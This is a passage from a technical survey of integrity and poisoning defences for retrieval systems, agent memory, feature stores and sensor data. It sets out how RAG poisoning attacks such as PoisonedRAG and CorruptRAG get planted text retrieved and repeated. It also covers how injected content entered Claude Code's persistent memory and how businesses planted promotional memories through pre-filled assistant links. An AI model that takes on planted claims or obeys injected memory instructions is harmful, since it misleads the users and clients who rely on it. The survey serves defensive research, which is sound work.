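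In May 2026, Wanger surveyed seven widely used vector stores, including Qdrant, Pinecone and FAISS, and found that none had a built-in check on the integrity of its embeddings.

Pins should add little storage or computation. A pin takes roughly 400 bytes, against about 12,000 for an embedding of 3,072 numbers, and checking it requires two hashes and one signature verification, without running an embedding model. But the software compares the text and the embedding with the pin only if the caller supplies them. A serving system that checks only the signature confirms that somebody once signed a pin, and will miss a changed embedding. A store that keeps only compressed codes can no longer produce the exact numbers that the signer hashed, so its operator would have to sign the codes or keep the original embeddings elsewhere.

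VectorPin alone does not ensure that a vector matches its text. The dishonest publisher from the start of this section could pin the official 2026 text to the steered embedding, and every check would pass. Wanger acknowledges this limit and two others. Someone with a stolen key can produce valid pins, and a text altered before embedding gets a pin that accurately records the altered version. The two approaches therefore work best in sequence, with the operator recomputing each embedding when it arrives and signing the pair only if the result matches the embedding received.

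The first version also let an attacker copy a whole record, including its pin, into another collection, unless the signer had added the collection and record names to the pin's optional fields. ThirdKey, the company behind VectorPin, has since released a second version that is incompatible with the first. Its documentation lists replaying and deleting pins among the attacks considered in the design. A verifier that requires a pin will detect a missing one, but, as with Merkle proofs, detecting that an entire record is missing requires a full manifest.

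### Replaying a search

The search can go wrong even when the texts and embeddings are correct. If a company rents its vector database from an outside provider, for example, the provider could search less thoroughly to save money, answer from last month's data, or leave out documents that embarrass a sponsor. Every chunk it returns could still pass its hash check and match its embedding.

One remedy is to let the customer repeat the search. The data's owner builds a Merkle tree over the embeddings and the links between them, and signs the root. For each question, the provider sends every embedding that the search visited, with proofs that they belong to the tree, and the customer's software follows the same path. This also stops the provider from cutting links, because the tree covers them. However, the provider has to send a lot of data. In a test with about a million text embeddings of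 3,072 numbers each, *Authenticated Approximate Nearest Neighbor Search in Outsourced Vector Databases* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that one question required 77.6 megabytes, 93% of it raw embeddings.

Their own system, VIDA, avoids sending the embeddings. It relies on the fact that the distance between a stored embedding x and a question q depends on only three numbers:

‖x − q‖² = ‖x‖² − 2(x · q) + ‖q‖²

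For the deduction chunk (4, 3) and the question (3, 4), this gives 25 − 2 × 24 + 25 = 2. The customer already knows the question, and the signed tree fixes the length of x, so the provider only needs to send x · q, here 24, with a proof that it is correct. VIDA combines the proofs for all the visited embeddings into one. On a simulated 4G connection, a search that returned 100 results took 0.63 seconds including verification, compared with 16.7 seconds for an earlier system that sends raw embeddings. But the owner took 5.5 times as long on average to prepare the index.

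VIDA's tree contains identifiers and embeddings but not the texts, so the customer still needs a manifest to check each text. Zhou and colleagues also assume that the owner is honest. If the owner signs a steered embedding, the replayed search will confirm the steered result.

### Proving a search in zero knowledge

A replay reveals part of the index to the customer, which a provider with a proprietary collection may not accept. A zero-knowledge proof instead shows a verifier that a computation on fixed data gave a certain result, without revealing the data. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short value such as a Merkle root that ties the provider to one version of the collection. It can then prove that a search of that version returned the chunks the customer received.

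Qiu, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *V3DB*, set out exactly what such a proof covers. Their database sorts its embeddings into groups, each with a centre, and compresses them with product quantisation. A search has five steps:

1. Measure the distance from the question to the centre of every group.
2. Choose the nearest groups.
3. Calculate the distances between the question and the codebook entries for those groups.
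4. Add up these distances to score every chunk in the chosen groups.
5. Return the chunks with the smallest totals.

The proof has to show that the provider carried out all five steps correctly on the committed data. Sorting is expensive to prove step by step, so V3DB lets the provider sort the distances privately and proves only that the sorted list is genuine. Suppose the distances are 5, 2 and 9, and the provider claims that the sorted list is 2, 5, 9. A random number, say 11, is enough to test whether both lists contain the same values:

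(11 − 5)(11 − 2)(11 − 9) = 108

(11 − 2)(11 − 5)(11 − 9) = 108

If the provider had replaced the 2 with a 3, the second product would be 96. The random number must depend on the lists, so the provider cannot choose false values to suit it. The proof then needs only a few simple comparisons to show that the chosen entries are in order and that no remaining entry is smaller. In the largest test, this and a similar shortcut for looking up distances cut the proving time from 527 seconds to 24.

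*VeriRAG* (Lin, Cui and colleagues, 2026) applies the same kind of proof to RAG services, where a dishonest provider might skip the retrieval or exaggerate the quality of its data. It likewise avoids proving the sorting in detail, and it merges chunks to reduce the work. *VERIF* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) covers searches that score the uncompressed embeddings in the chosen groups.

| System | Data in the test | Time to create a proof | Time to check it |
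|---|---|---|---|
| VeriRAG | 37 gigabytes | 96 seconds | 3 seconds |
| V3DB, largest comparison | Room for 65,536 embeddings | 24 seconds | 0.01 seconds |
| VERIF | 32 million short embeddings | 5.9 seconds | 0.6–1.5 seconds for both VERIF tests |
| VERIF | 8 million embeddings of 768 numbers | 11.6 seconds | As above |

The rows can't be used to rank the systems, because the data and search methods differ. Results also depend heavily on settings, even within one system. V3DB needed 6 to 29 seconds for a collection of a million embeddings, less than it needed for one of 65,536, because it searched 1/128 of the groups in the larger collection and an eighth of them in the smaller one. The smaller test also used 447 gibibytes of memory on a server with 256 processor cores.

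Databases that search by following links are harder to check, because the path changes with each question. *zkRAG* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a search over a million embeddings in 50 seconds on a single processor thread. The system in *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) also hides the question from the provider. It answers within seconds, but the privacy depends on two servers that do not collude.

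Taxpayers will not wait 96 seconds for each answer. Qiu and colleagues intend V3DB for disputes, so the provider answers at normal speed and creates a proof only when a customer challenges a result. That suits patent and legal searches, where missing a document could be costly and the customer has time to wait for a proof. GOV.UK Chat would gain less from V3DB because the government owns the data, so its staff could repeat a sample of past searches on a trusted copy and compare the results.

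A valid proof also does not show that the committed collection is trustworthy. Qiu and colleagues note that a provider can commit to an outdated or manipulated collection and then search it faithfully, and they leave it to signed manifests and public logs to establish which version is authorised. If the committed collection contains the dishonest publisher's 2026 chunk with its steered embedding, the proof will correctly confirm that this chunk came first. V3DB also accepts the question's embedding without proving that it matches the user's words.

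## What can be done about documents and memories that are authentic but false or hostile?

Suppose a stranger posts on a tax forum that the 2027 standard deduction for single taxpayers is $18,600, and the tax-help assistant ingests the forum. The ingestion software hashes the post, computes its embedding and signs the pair. Every later check will pass, because the stored text is exactly what the stranger wrote. If an agent saves the figure from the post in its memory, that note will pass too, because its signature correctly shows that the agent wrote it.

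No tamper check can detect false or hostile text that an attacker supplied in the first place, because that text matches its record. The operator has to look at other things, such as who wrote the text, how it is written, whether other sources agree with it, or what the system would do in response to it.

### How planted documents reach the answer

*PoisonedRAG* (2024) introduced this kind of attack on RAG. One part of each planted text matches the user's question, so the search returns the text, and another part supports a false answer, so the model repeats that answer. With five planted texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 genuine ones, the attack succeeded on 97% of the targeted questions. The size of the store offered little protection because the model receives only the few highest-ranking passages.

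Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 attacks and seven defences on 15 datasets in *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. In their main test on Natural Questions, PoisonedRAG succeeded only 62% of the time. They traced much of the shortfall to the language model that writes the planted texts. Their default, GPT-4o-mini, often failed to write a convincing text, while GPT-4.1 raised the success rate to 84%. They estimated that GPT-4.1 would cost $96 for the test's 100 questions, or about a dollar each. Somebody who wants to change one tax figure could easily afford that, so the benchmark's main results probably understate this attack.

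*Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) describes CorruptRAG, an attack designed to work with only one planted text per question. The stronger of its two versions succeeded 88% of the time in the benchmark, but apparently with more than one text per question. The benchmark's retrieval score is 1 when the five passages that the model reads are exactly the planted ones. A single planted text could score at most 0.33, but CorruptRAG scored 0.95, so planted texts must have filled nearly all five places. This is a harsh test for any defence that relies on honest passages.

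*ShieldRAG* (2026) tested the effect of fewer. Before any attack, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, answered 55% of the questions in one dataset correctly. At the lowest of five levels of poisoning, it gave the attacker's answer to 33% of questions, but its accuracy fell only to 50%. Most of the attacker's successes at that level were therefore on questions the model would have got wrong or declined anyway. At the highest level, it gave the attacker's answer to 88% of questions and the correct answer to 10%.

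Adding more correct texts to the collection can make poisoning attacks less successful. Zhang and colleagues' 15 datasets include enlarged versions with up to 30 more correct texts for each targeted question. On Natural Questions, this cut PoisonedRAG's success rate from 62% to 3% and CorruptRAG's from 88% to 20%. But each added text began with the targeted question, which raised its search ranking in the same way that PoisonedRAG raises the ranking of its own texts. An operator could add such texts only for questions it expects. The operator of a tax assistant, for example, might publish several official pages that ask and answer the most common questions in users' own words.

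### Allow-lists and trust labels

All 13 attacks in the benchmark assume that the attacker can get text into the store. An allow-list blocks this by limiting the ingestion software to named sources. If the tax assistant accepts only pages that the IRS publishes, the forum post never enters the store, however well written it is.

An allow-list limits what a system can cover. GOV.UK Chat can manage with one publisher because its users want the government's own guidance, but an agent that compares hotels or researches a medical question needs sources that nobody has vetted. An allow-list also fails if it names whole websites. Microsoft (2026) warns that an assistant that treats a site as authoritative may treat strangers' comments there the same way. The list therefore has to distinguish articles from comments, and it still lets in anything an authorised writer publishes.

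A trust label is a milder measure. The system keeps the forum post but records that it came from a forum, and treats it differently from an official page. Even when the label comes from the system's own records and not from the text, the model may ignore it if it only appears in the prompt. If ordinary software outside the model uses that label to rank passages, count votes or block actions, an attacker's text cannot stop the system from applying it.

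### Scanning for hidden and unnatural text

A recruiter can't see the white-on-white instructions in OWASP's résumé example, but the model receives them. To find such text, software can render the page as a person would see it, read the words from the image, and compare them with the words that the ingestion code extracted. Words that appear only in the extracted text are worth checking, though some will be harmless, such as picture descriptions for blind readers or the contents of a closed menu. The comparison can't catch the forum post, because its false figure is visible.

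Another kind of scan looks for unnatural writing, because some attacks insert strings of odd words that a program has optimised to make the search retrieve the text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, and a perplexity filter removes texts that score above a threshold. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several documents, the filter cut the success of one such attack from 100% to 57%. But PoisonedRAG plants fluent texts, and on Natural Questions the filter reduced its success only from 62% to 60%. A filter for unusually long embedding vectors reduced it only to 61%. Zhang and colleagues point out that a large store already contains many styles of writing, so no single threshold separates genuine texts from planted ones.

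### Filtering outliers

*RAGSentinel* (2026) compares the retrieved documents with each other instead of with a fixed threshold. It adds each document to the question separately, runs the result through a small model, and measures how far and in which direction the document shifts the model's internal numbers. Documents that support the same answer tend to cause similar shifts, so the software finds the center of these shifts and removes the documents whose shifts are far from it.

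A filter based on the median shift can fail when planted documents outnumber genuine ones. In a simplified example where each shift is a single number, four genuine documents cause shifts of 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.1, and a planted one causes a shift of 5.0. The median is 1.0, so the filter removes the planted document. With three planted documents at 5.0 and two genuine ones at 1.0, the median is 5.0, and the filter removes the genuine documents. RAGSentinel explicitly assumes an honest majority, and its illustration has two planted documents among ten.

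TrustRAG, by Zhou, Lee and colleagues, also starts by grouping the retrieved passages and discarding suspicious groups. The model then answers from the remaining passages and its own knowledge. The blockchain system of the same name by Liu, Che and Li is unrelated.

It did best in the benchmark. On Natural Questions, it kept the success rate of all seven attacks that aim at a specific false answer to 3–6%. But its accuracy was only 68–72%, compared with 82% for an ordinary, unattacked system, and on HotpotQA it was 56–61%, compared with 92%. According to the logs, the filter often threw out every passage, even when all of them were genuine. Accuracy also barely changed from one attack to the next, as one would expect if the model was answering mostly from memory. Answering from memory works for old facts in Wikipedia, but not for a figure newer than the model, such as the 2027 standard deduction.

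### Answering from each passage before voting

A model that reads five passages together does not count how many support each answer, so one persuasive text can outweigh four plain ones. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) proposes RobustRAG, in which the model answers the question separately from each passage, or each small group of passages, and software then combines the answers.

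Suppose the assistant retrieves five passages about the 2027 deduction. If one is the forum post and the other four are correct, the vote is four to one for $16,600, so the assistant gives the right answer. If the attacker has planted three, the vote is three to two for $18,600. In general, if all n passages would have given the correct answer and the attacker replaces k of them, the correct answer keeps n − k votes and the false one gets at most k. The correct answer therefore wins if k is less than n/2, whatever the planted texts contain. "Certifiably robust" refers to this kind of guarantee, although RobustRAG's actual methods are more complicated because its answers are free text.

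The guarantee depends on several passages containing the answer. In the original Natural Questions collection, the search usually finds only one that does. The other three or four lead the model to reply that it doesn't know, and one planted passage is then enough for a tie:

| Passages retrieved | Votes for $16,600 | Votes for $18,600 | No answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct, one planted | 4 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
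| Two correct, three planted | 2 | 3 | 0 | False |
| One correct, one planted, three off the point | 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |

Software that compares whole answers would split the votes between "Mount Everest" and "Sagarmatha", even though both name the same mountain. RobustRAG can compare keywords instead. The method needs a separate run of the model for each passage or group of passages. Larger groups need fewer runs, but a single planted passage can spoil the answer from its whole group.

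In the benchmark, RobustRAG cut the seven attacks' success rates on Natural Questions to 23–31%, but accuracy was still only 39–46%. The attacks succeeded less often than one would expect with a voting defense, given that nearly all of the passages were planted. The model's own knowledge may have helped when it composed the final answer.

Results for another attack, Phantom, suggest how much accuracy RobustRAG can lose when there is little to defend against. Phantom tries to make the model refuse to answer. On Natural Questions, it failed completely against an undefended system, which answered 99% of the questions correctly. With RobustRAG, accuracy fell to 84% and refusals rose to 14%, probably because many passages do not contain the answer, so "I don't know" can win the vote.

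The table compares the seven defences on Natural Questions. Each cell gives the share of questions that received the attacker's answer, then the share that received the correct one.

| Defence | Method | PoisonedRAG | CorruptRAG, stronger version |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 62% / 27% | 88% / 4% |
| Paraphrasing | Rewords the question before the search | 62% / 25% | 83% / 4% |
| Perplexity filter | Removes unnatural text | 60% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
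| Norm filter | Removes texts with unusually long embeddings | 61% / 27% | 89% / 4% |
| InstructRAG | Asks the model to judge whether the passages are useful | 57% / 39% | 62% / 37% |
| AstuteRAG | Merges the passages with what the model already knows | 58% / 39% | 69% / 23% |
| RobustRAG | Answers from each passage separately | 31% / 43% | 26% / 46% |
| TrustRAG (Zhou and colleagues) | Filters groups, then uses the model's knowledge | 5% / 68% | 4% / 70% |

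InstructRAG and AstuteRAG seem to work better against attacks that only try to make the model refuse. They cut the success rate of one such attack from 87% to 1% or less, probably because a model that can already answer the question need not rely on a text that says the answer is unavailable. All of these results come from GPT-4o-mini. When Zhang and colleagues tested ten models without defences, all were vulnerable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet was much more resistant than the rest. Current models may be more resistant than those tested.

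ShieldRAG, which searches separately for evidence on each candidate answer, has since reported stronger results. With Llama 3.1 8B and five planted documents per question, it answered 85–87% of questions from Natural Questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to at most 2% when all the planted documents came from one attack method. When the attacker mixed methods, it answered 77% correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 5%. The mixed result is the better guide to real attacks, because an attacker has no reason to use only one method.

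*PRA-RAG* (2026) offers a different guarantee, an upper limit on how far planted passages can shift the meaning of the combined material. It addresses false statements, not hidden instructions. It also requires a minimum accuracy, because a system could otherwise resist every attack by refusing every question. This limit may be of little use for numbers, however. If the method measures meaning with embeddings, which change little when a figure changes, even a very strict limit could let the $18,600 figure through.

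Voting and outlier filters, like RAGShield's comparison of figures, favour whatever claim most documents contain. In August 2025, if four pages had given the old $15,000 deduction and one had given the new $15,750, voting would have selected the old figure even without an attacker.

A plain vote also counts several passages written by one person as separate votes. The operator can instead allow one vote per source, or weight the votes by trust label. If an official page counts as five votes and a forum post as one, a single IRS page outweighs three planted posts by five to three. Weighting would also have solved the August 2025 problem if the system had given the new official page enough weight. However, whoever controls an official page can then decide the answer alone.

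### Why one bad memory can act for weeks

An agent's memory is harder to protect than a document store because the agent writes to it as it works. Suppose an agent that manages a client's taxes reads the forum post in January and saves a note that the 2027 deduction is $18,600. A moderator deletes the post the next day, but the note stays in the agent's memory, and the agent uses it to calculate the client's quarterly payments in April and June.

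A planted document affects an answer only when the search retrieves it, but many agents load their saved notes into every prompt. The note may also not mention the forum, so neither the client nor the agent has a reason to doubt it. If the agent then saves the June calculation, the false figure will be in two notes, and the second will look like independent support for the first.

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) measured how long the effect lasts by placing zero to eight other sessions between the planted memory and the task it was meant to influence. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 51–61% of the time throughout that range. Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*, describes an attack on Google's Gemini in which planted text altered the assistant's behaviour weeks later. Developers increasingly adapt agents by giving them memories instead of retraining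 them, and Sotiropoulos argues that this moves the risks of fine-tuning from controlled training pipelines into systems already in use.

Hostile content can enter an agent's memory during routine work. OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026) describes a case that Cisco researchers demonstrated in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. A developer copied a software project, let the agent help set it up, and approved the installation of some missing packages. Malicious content in the project then spread to the agent's permanent memory and to settings that applied to all of the developer's projects. It also reached the system prompt, the instructions that the model treats as most authoritative, and survived reboots. Anthropic responded by removing user memories from the system prompt, so they no longer have its authority, but a false memory can still mislead a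 model from a less privileged position.

*MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents with planted memories. Without a defence, 55–67% of their responses shifted towards what the attacker wanted. The same agents completed 91–97% of tasks correctly with clean memories, so an ordinary quality test would not reveal the problem. Planted memories from tools or other agents did more damage than those from users.

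Attack success rates depend heavily on the set-up. An earlier attack planted memories by asking the agent questions, and its developers reported that over 95% of attempts to plant a memory succeeded. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) argues that those tests largely used idealised conditions. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) makes a similar criticism of an attack through web pages, which needed the agent to save the same text hundreds of times. A memory system that discards duplicates would stop that attack.

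### Companies that plant recommendations

The clearest evidence of memory poisoning outside the laboratory comes from marketing. Over 60 days, Microsoft's security researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts designed to plant promotional memories. The prompts came from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health, finance and, in one case, computer security.

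The usual method was a button on a web page that offered to summarise the page with AI. Clicking it opened the user's assistant with a request already filled in. The request included both a prompt for a summary and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Some versions also included whole paragraphs of advertising. Free software lets any website add such a button.

Such requests arrive through the user's input box after the user clicks a link, so a provenance system that distinguishes only between "user" and "web page" will attribute the company's text to the user. To avoid this, the system would need to record that the text came from a link.

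Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. The results varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases its researchers could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. The count of 50 prompts also does not show how many people clicked. Still, the practice could easily spread, because the attackers were marketing departments that had a cheap tool and did not need to break into anything.

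Microsoft advises users to look through their assistant's saved memories and delete any they don't recognise. Security teams can search emails and chat messages for links that open an assistant with a prompt containing words such as "remember" or "trusted". This search will find copies of the existing tools but miss requests phrased differently.

### OWASP's entry on memory and what its software can check

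OWASP (2025) lists memory and context poisoning as ASI06 among its risks for agents. The entry covers saved memories, RAG stores and the text currently in an agent's prompt.

In *Preventing Memory and Context Poisoning in AI Agents*, Velida goes through the OWASP entry's nine guidelines as they apply to a small health-tracking assistant. They begin with encryption and restricted access, which help against someone attacking the memory store. Most of the others deal with content that arrives legitimately. OWASP recommends scanning new memories before saving them, keeping users' memories apart, recording sources, and preventing an agent from treating its own output as trusted evidence. It also recommends expiry dates for unverified memories and a way to restore an earlier state. For memories with serious consequences, it asks for two forms of support, such as a good provenance score and a person's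 approval.

OWASP offers a free program called Agent Memory Guard, which checks everything an agent reads from or writes to its memory. For values that should never change, such as a user's identity number, it stores a SHA-256 hash and reports any mismatch. This ordinary integrity check works however an attacker words the replacement. But most memories are supposed to change, and a new note has no earlier version to compare it with. For those, the program relies on detectors that look for passwords and other secrets, signs of injected instructions, attempts to overwrite protected fields, and entries of unusual size.

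Help Net Security's *OWASP Agent Memory Guard* (2026) reports a test in which the program caught 37 of 40 attacks and raised no false alarms on 15 harmless entries. The median check took 59 microseconds. The program missed two access keys that were slightly longer than the detector's fixed pattern and one entry of 58,913 bytes, just below the size limit.

These results provide limited reassurance. The test included only 15 harmless entries, so its result is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true false-alarm rate of up to 18%. The project compiled the attacks by hand and has not yet tested the program against people who know its published rules. More importantly, none of the four categories in the test covers a plain false statement. The detectors have nothing to flag in a note that falsely gives the deduction as $18,600, because the note is short, contains no instruction or secret, and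 touches no protected field.

Other work suggests this is a general problem with scanning. In MemPoison, a filter that cleans memories reduced the share of corrupted responses to 27% overall, but the share ranged from 8% at the easiest of three difficulty levels to 37% at the hardest. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that existing defences against injected instructions don't fully cover memory poisoning. It also found that agents which save and recall more freely do better on long tasks but give attackers more openings, so developers can't reduce the risk without losing some of that performance.

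### Recording the origin of each memory

The defence with the best measured results restricts how an agent can use a memory entry based on the entry's origin, without judging its content. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* attaches an origin to every entry when the agent saves it. The agent may read an entry from an untrusted origin, but the software blocks it from using a value from that entry in an action with serious consequences unless the value has first gained a higher status.

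For example, a web page might plant a memory that tax refunds should go to a certain bank account. When the agent later tries to send a refund there, the software finds that the account number came from a web page and blocks the transfer, no matter how plausible the memory is or how many sessions have passed.

The researchers made 1,152 attempts using four published attacks against eight models. None succeeded with the defence in place, compared with 38.2% against undefended agents. The agents completed 264 of 384 ordinary tasks both with and without the defence. For attacks like these, zero successes in 1,152 attempts puts the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate at about 0.3%.

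One attack tries to make the agent send private data to the attacker's address, and it succeeded 78.5% of the time against undefended agents. One alternative defence, which traced each memory's history and looked for conflicts with known values, did not lower this rate, because a new address conflicts with nothing. A second, which used a language model to judge the content, still let 43.8% through. Attacks succeeded again when the researchers removed the binding to an origin from their own system, which shows that the binding made the difference.

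The rule for raising a value's status matters as much as the binding. Without one, the agents completed fewer ordinary tasks, since much of what they need comes from sources that nobody has vouched for. If the rule is lax, as when a user approves every request, the planted account number would get through. The defence also covers only the agent's actions. If the client merely asks what the deduction is, the agent can still repeat $18,600 from the forum. An operator could extend the rule to answers by requiring the agent to name the origin of any figure it takes from memory.

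### Quarantine, expiry and rollback

Quarantine keeps new memories separate until they have been checked. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) proposes two stores. The agent can write freely to the first, which holds untrusted candidates. The agent loads the second automatically, but only the software that runs the agent can promote entries to it, and those entries must be structured and carry little authority. For the tax agent, the second store might accept "filing status: single" but not a paragraph of advice on how to prepare a return. This makes memory less expressive, which the researchers describe as a deliberate trade-off.

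Expiry limits how long a bad memory can act. RAND's *Memory Management, Delete When Able, Encrypt or Purge Stored Prompts and Results* recommends disabling, encrypting or purging memories that an agent no longer needs. Velida suggests a gradual version, in which each message's trust score T falls with its age in days, t:

T = T₀ × e^(−0.01t)

The agent ignores messages that score below 0.5, unless a person has verified them. If T₀ is 1, the score falls to 0.5 after ln 2 / 0.01, or about 69 days. In Velida's example code, every message starts at 1 regardless of its source. The agent would therefore keep using the false deduction it saved in January until March, and would stop using a correct note from the same day at the same time. If forum material started at 0.4, the agent would ignore it from the first day, but this again requires a reliable record of origin.

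Rollback repairs the damage afterwards. Agent Memory Guard can save snapshots of an agent's memory and restore one that the operator knows to be good, but identifying a good snapshot is difficult. If the operator discovers the false deduction in June, a snapshot from the week before contains it too. Restoring one from early January would remove it, along with five months of genuine notes about the client.

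Per-entry provenance allows a more precise repair. If each note records the sources and earlier notes behind it, the operator can find the January note, follow the links to the April and June calculations, and delete only those three entries. Tracing a memory's history helps with this kind of clean-up, although it did not prevent the data theft in the experiment above. The client will still have to correct the two payments that the agent calculated from the false figure.

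## How are live features and sensor readings checked before a prediction?

Models for fraud scoring, maintenance and recommendation take rows of numbers and categories as input. A single row rarely shows whether somebody has tampered with it, since a vibration reading of 4.0 is as plausible as one of 7.6. The operator therefore has to compare the row with something else, such as a list of rules, the training data or readings from other sensors.

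### Features without an original

A bank's fraud model might use the number of payments an account made in the past hour. A feature store computes such values in advance and often keeps them in two databases. *The Hopsworks Feature Store for Machine Learning* (2024) describes an offline store that handles large batches of feature data and an online store that supplies values quickly for live predictions. As an example of the scale involved, *FeatInsight* (2025) reports on a bank with about 4.5 million transactions a day and more than 784 online features.

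A payment count that the bank's software computed two seconds ago has no published original to compare with, unlike a tax chunk. *Feature Freshness Budgets for Real-Time ML Inference Under Stream Lag* (Rajula, 2026) explains that a served feature is a copy of a source that keeps changing. The software could sign each count as it writes it, which would expose later tampering in the store, but it would also give a wrong count a valid signature.

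The closest thing to an original copy of the count is the log of payments it was computed from. If an attacker cannot alter that log, the bank can recount the payments and compare the result with the stored count. Rajula's test pipeline did this for every request by querying a complete event log in a separate database. A busy bank might do it for only a sample of predictions, because it built the feature store to avoid such queries.

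Both calculations have to follow the same definition, which is difficult. *KONTOGRAPH* (Abolfadl, 2026) describes a system for detecting money laundering that was tested on 1.56 million simulated payments. Abolfadl defined each of 29 features once and compiled the definitions into separate programs for historical, streaming and live data. Automated tests then compared the historical and live results, and checked that changing later payments never changed an earlier value. The tests exposed three errors that code review had missed. One gave every new account a history of one payment instead of none, and another confused the payments an account had sent with those it had received. If a bank's comparison produced mismatches like these every day, its staff could easily overlook one that an attacker caused.

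A correct count can also be too old. Rajula proves an upper limit on a feature's age:

age ≤ L + W + d

L is the time that events take to reach the software, W is the interval between recalculations, and d is the delay in reading the result. For one fraud feature in the study, L was 15 seconds and W was 10 seconds, so the feature's age varied between about 15 and 25 seconds. A check that rejected anything older than 15 seconds would always reject this feature. In a simulation with five features, when the age limit was half the worst-case age, the software discarded every feature, so 92% of decisions were wrong. When the limit was 52% of the worst-case age, 0.4% were wrong.

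An age check also guards against a fault that Rajula found while building the real pipeline. An early version recalculated a feature only when a new message arrived, so if the source stopped sending messages, the feature kept its last value indefinitely. If the water company's software had the same fault, an attacker could block a failing pump's messages, and the pump's vibration average would stay at a healthy value.

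### Writing a schema

A model will return a prediction for almost any row of numbers, so bad data often causes no error message. *Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues, 2019) describes an early system Google built to address this. Hundreds of product teams used it to check several petabytes of production data a day.

Validation starts with a schema, a set of rules that every row should satisfy. The water company's might include these:

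| Feature | Type | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Vibration (mm per second) | Decimal number | Between 0 and 20, never missing |
| Hours since last service | Whole number | 0 or more |
| Pump type | Category | Centrifugal, piston or screw |

TensorFlow's open-source data-validation library, which belongs to the same Google platform, can infer a schema from the training data. Its guide describes the result as a best effort that developers should review. For example, if no pump in the training data had gone 5,000 hours without a service, developers would still have to decide whether 5,001 is an error. Amazon's equivalent is a file of constraints on types, missing values, negative numbers and allowed categories, according to AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*.

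The pump schema would reject a negative vibration reading, the text "n/a", or a reading of 7.62 recorded as 762. A switch from millimetres to inches would pass, because the same reading in inches, 0.30, is still within the allowed range of 0 to 20.

### Comparing serving data with training data

The next step looks at many rows together. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* distinguishes training-serving skew, a difference between the serving data and the training data, from drift, a change in the serving data over time. Tampering can also trigger a drift alarm, because the test measures only the size of the change.

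Suppose a fraud model uses the payment channel as a feature:

| Channel | Share in training | Share in service | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Website | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Phone app | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

A common test compares the largest difference, called the L-infinity distance, with a threshold. Here the distance is 0.2. The default threshold in Google Cloud's *The ML.TFDV_VALIDATE function* is 0.3, so this shift would not raise an alert. Amazon's default is 0.1, so the same shift would count as a violation. TensorFlow's guide advises using experiments and subject knowledge to set the threshold. According to AWS's *Create a Baseline*, Amazon's monitoring service is now closed to new customers, but existing customers can keep using it.

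The right threshold also depends on the number of rows. In a sample of 20 payments, chance alone typically moves a share of 0.5 by about 0.11, so a difference of 0.2 would be weak evidence of a real change. With 10,000 payments, chance typically moves it by only about 0.005, so the same difference would be clear evidence.

Numerical features need a different calculation because they have no fixed categories. Amazon's tool compares the share of readings below each value in training and in service, and uses the largest difference. If 80% of vibration readings were below 5 mm per second in training and only 65% are in service, the difference at that value is 0.15. Google's tool uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap (with logarithms to base 2). The channel shift above would have a divergence of only about 0.04,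 so an operator who changes the measure has to choose a new threshold.

Too many false alarms can make staff ignore the real ones. *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning* (Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) presents a validation method that was tested in a case study at a large technology company. Its precision, the share of alarms that are correct, was on average 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

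These comparisons work best on errors that affect many rows. If all 1,000 of the water company's pumps switched to inches, the distribution would shift and the test would detect it. But if an attacker makes one failing pump report 4.0 instead of 7.6, no cumulative share changes by more than 0.001, and the false reading still satisfies the schema. A fraudster who changes one account's recent payment count from 14 to 0 alters only one of the bank's millions of rows, and replaces an unusual value with an ordinary one.

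### Authenticating a reading

A message authentication code (MAC) can protect an individual reading in transit. In the toy version from earlier, the sensor starts from its secret, 42, and processes a three-digit message counter followed by the reading. For message 118 and a reading of 7.62, it processes 118762 and gets 129. If an attacker on the network changes the reading to 4.00, the correct code becomes 049, but the attacker can't calculate that code without the secret.

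The counter prevents replay, in which an attacker records a genuine message and sends it again later. Suppose message 094 reported a healthy 4.00 with the code 627. If an attacker resends it after the serving system has accepted message 117, the system rejects it because its number is too low, even though its code is still valid. If the attacker changes the number to 118, the code no longer matches. A gap in the numbers also shows that messages are missing, though the cause may be an unreliable network rather than an attack.

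A counter alone does not reveal delay, since an attacker can hold back a pump's messages and deliver them in order a day late. The sensor can include the measurement time in the authenticated message so the serving system can reject readings that are too old.

A MAC protects the network but not the sensor or the processing programs, which *False Data Injection Attacks in Internet of Things and Deep Learning enabled Predictive Analytics* (2019) lists as the other routes for falsifying a maintenance model's readings. If somebody slips a rubber pad under the vibration sensor, the device actually measures 4.0 and produces a valid code for it. A MAC also doesn't protect readings before they reach the device that adds the code, which matters if old sensors send their readings by wire to the small computer on site and it adds the code. Once the serving system has checked the code, a compromised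 averaging program can still write a false average to the feature store.

### Checking sensors against each other

Physical laws limit which combinations of readings are possible. Suppose a water main carries 100 litres per second to a junction, where it splits into branches carrying 60 and 40. If the junction doesn't leak or store water, the inflow must equal the sum of the outflows, so an attacker who changes only one meter's reading breaks this equality.

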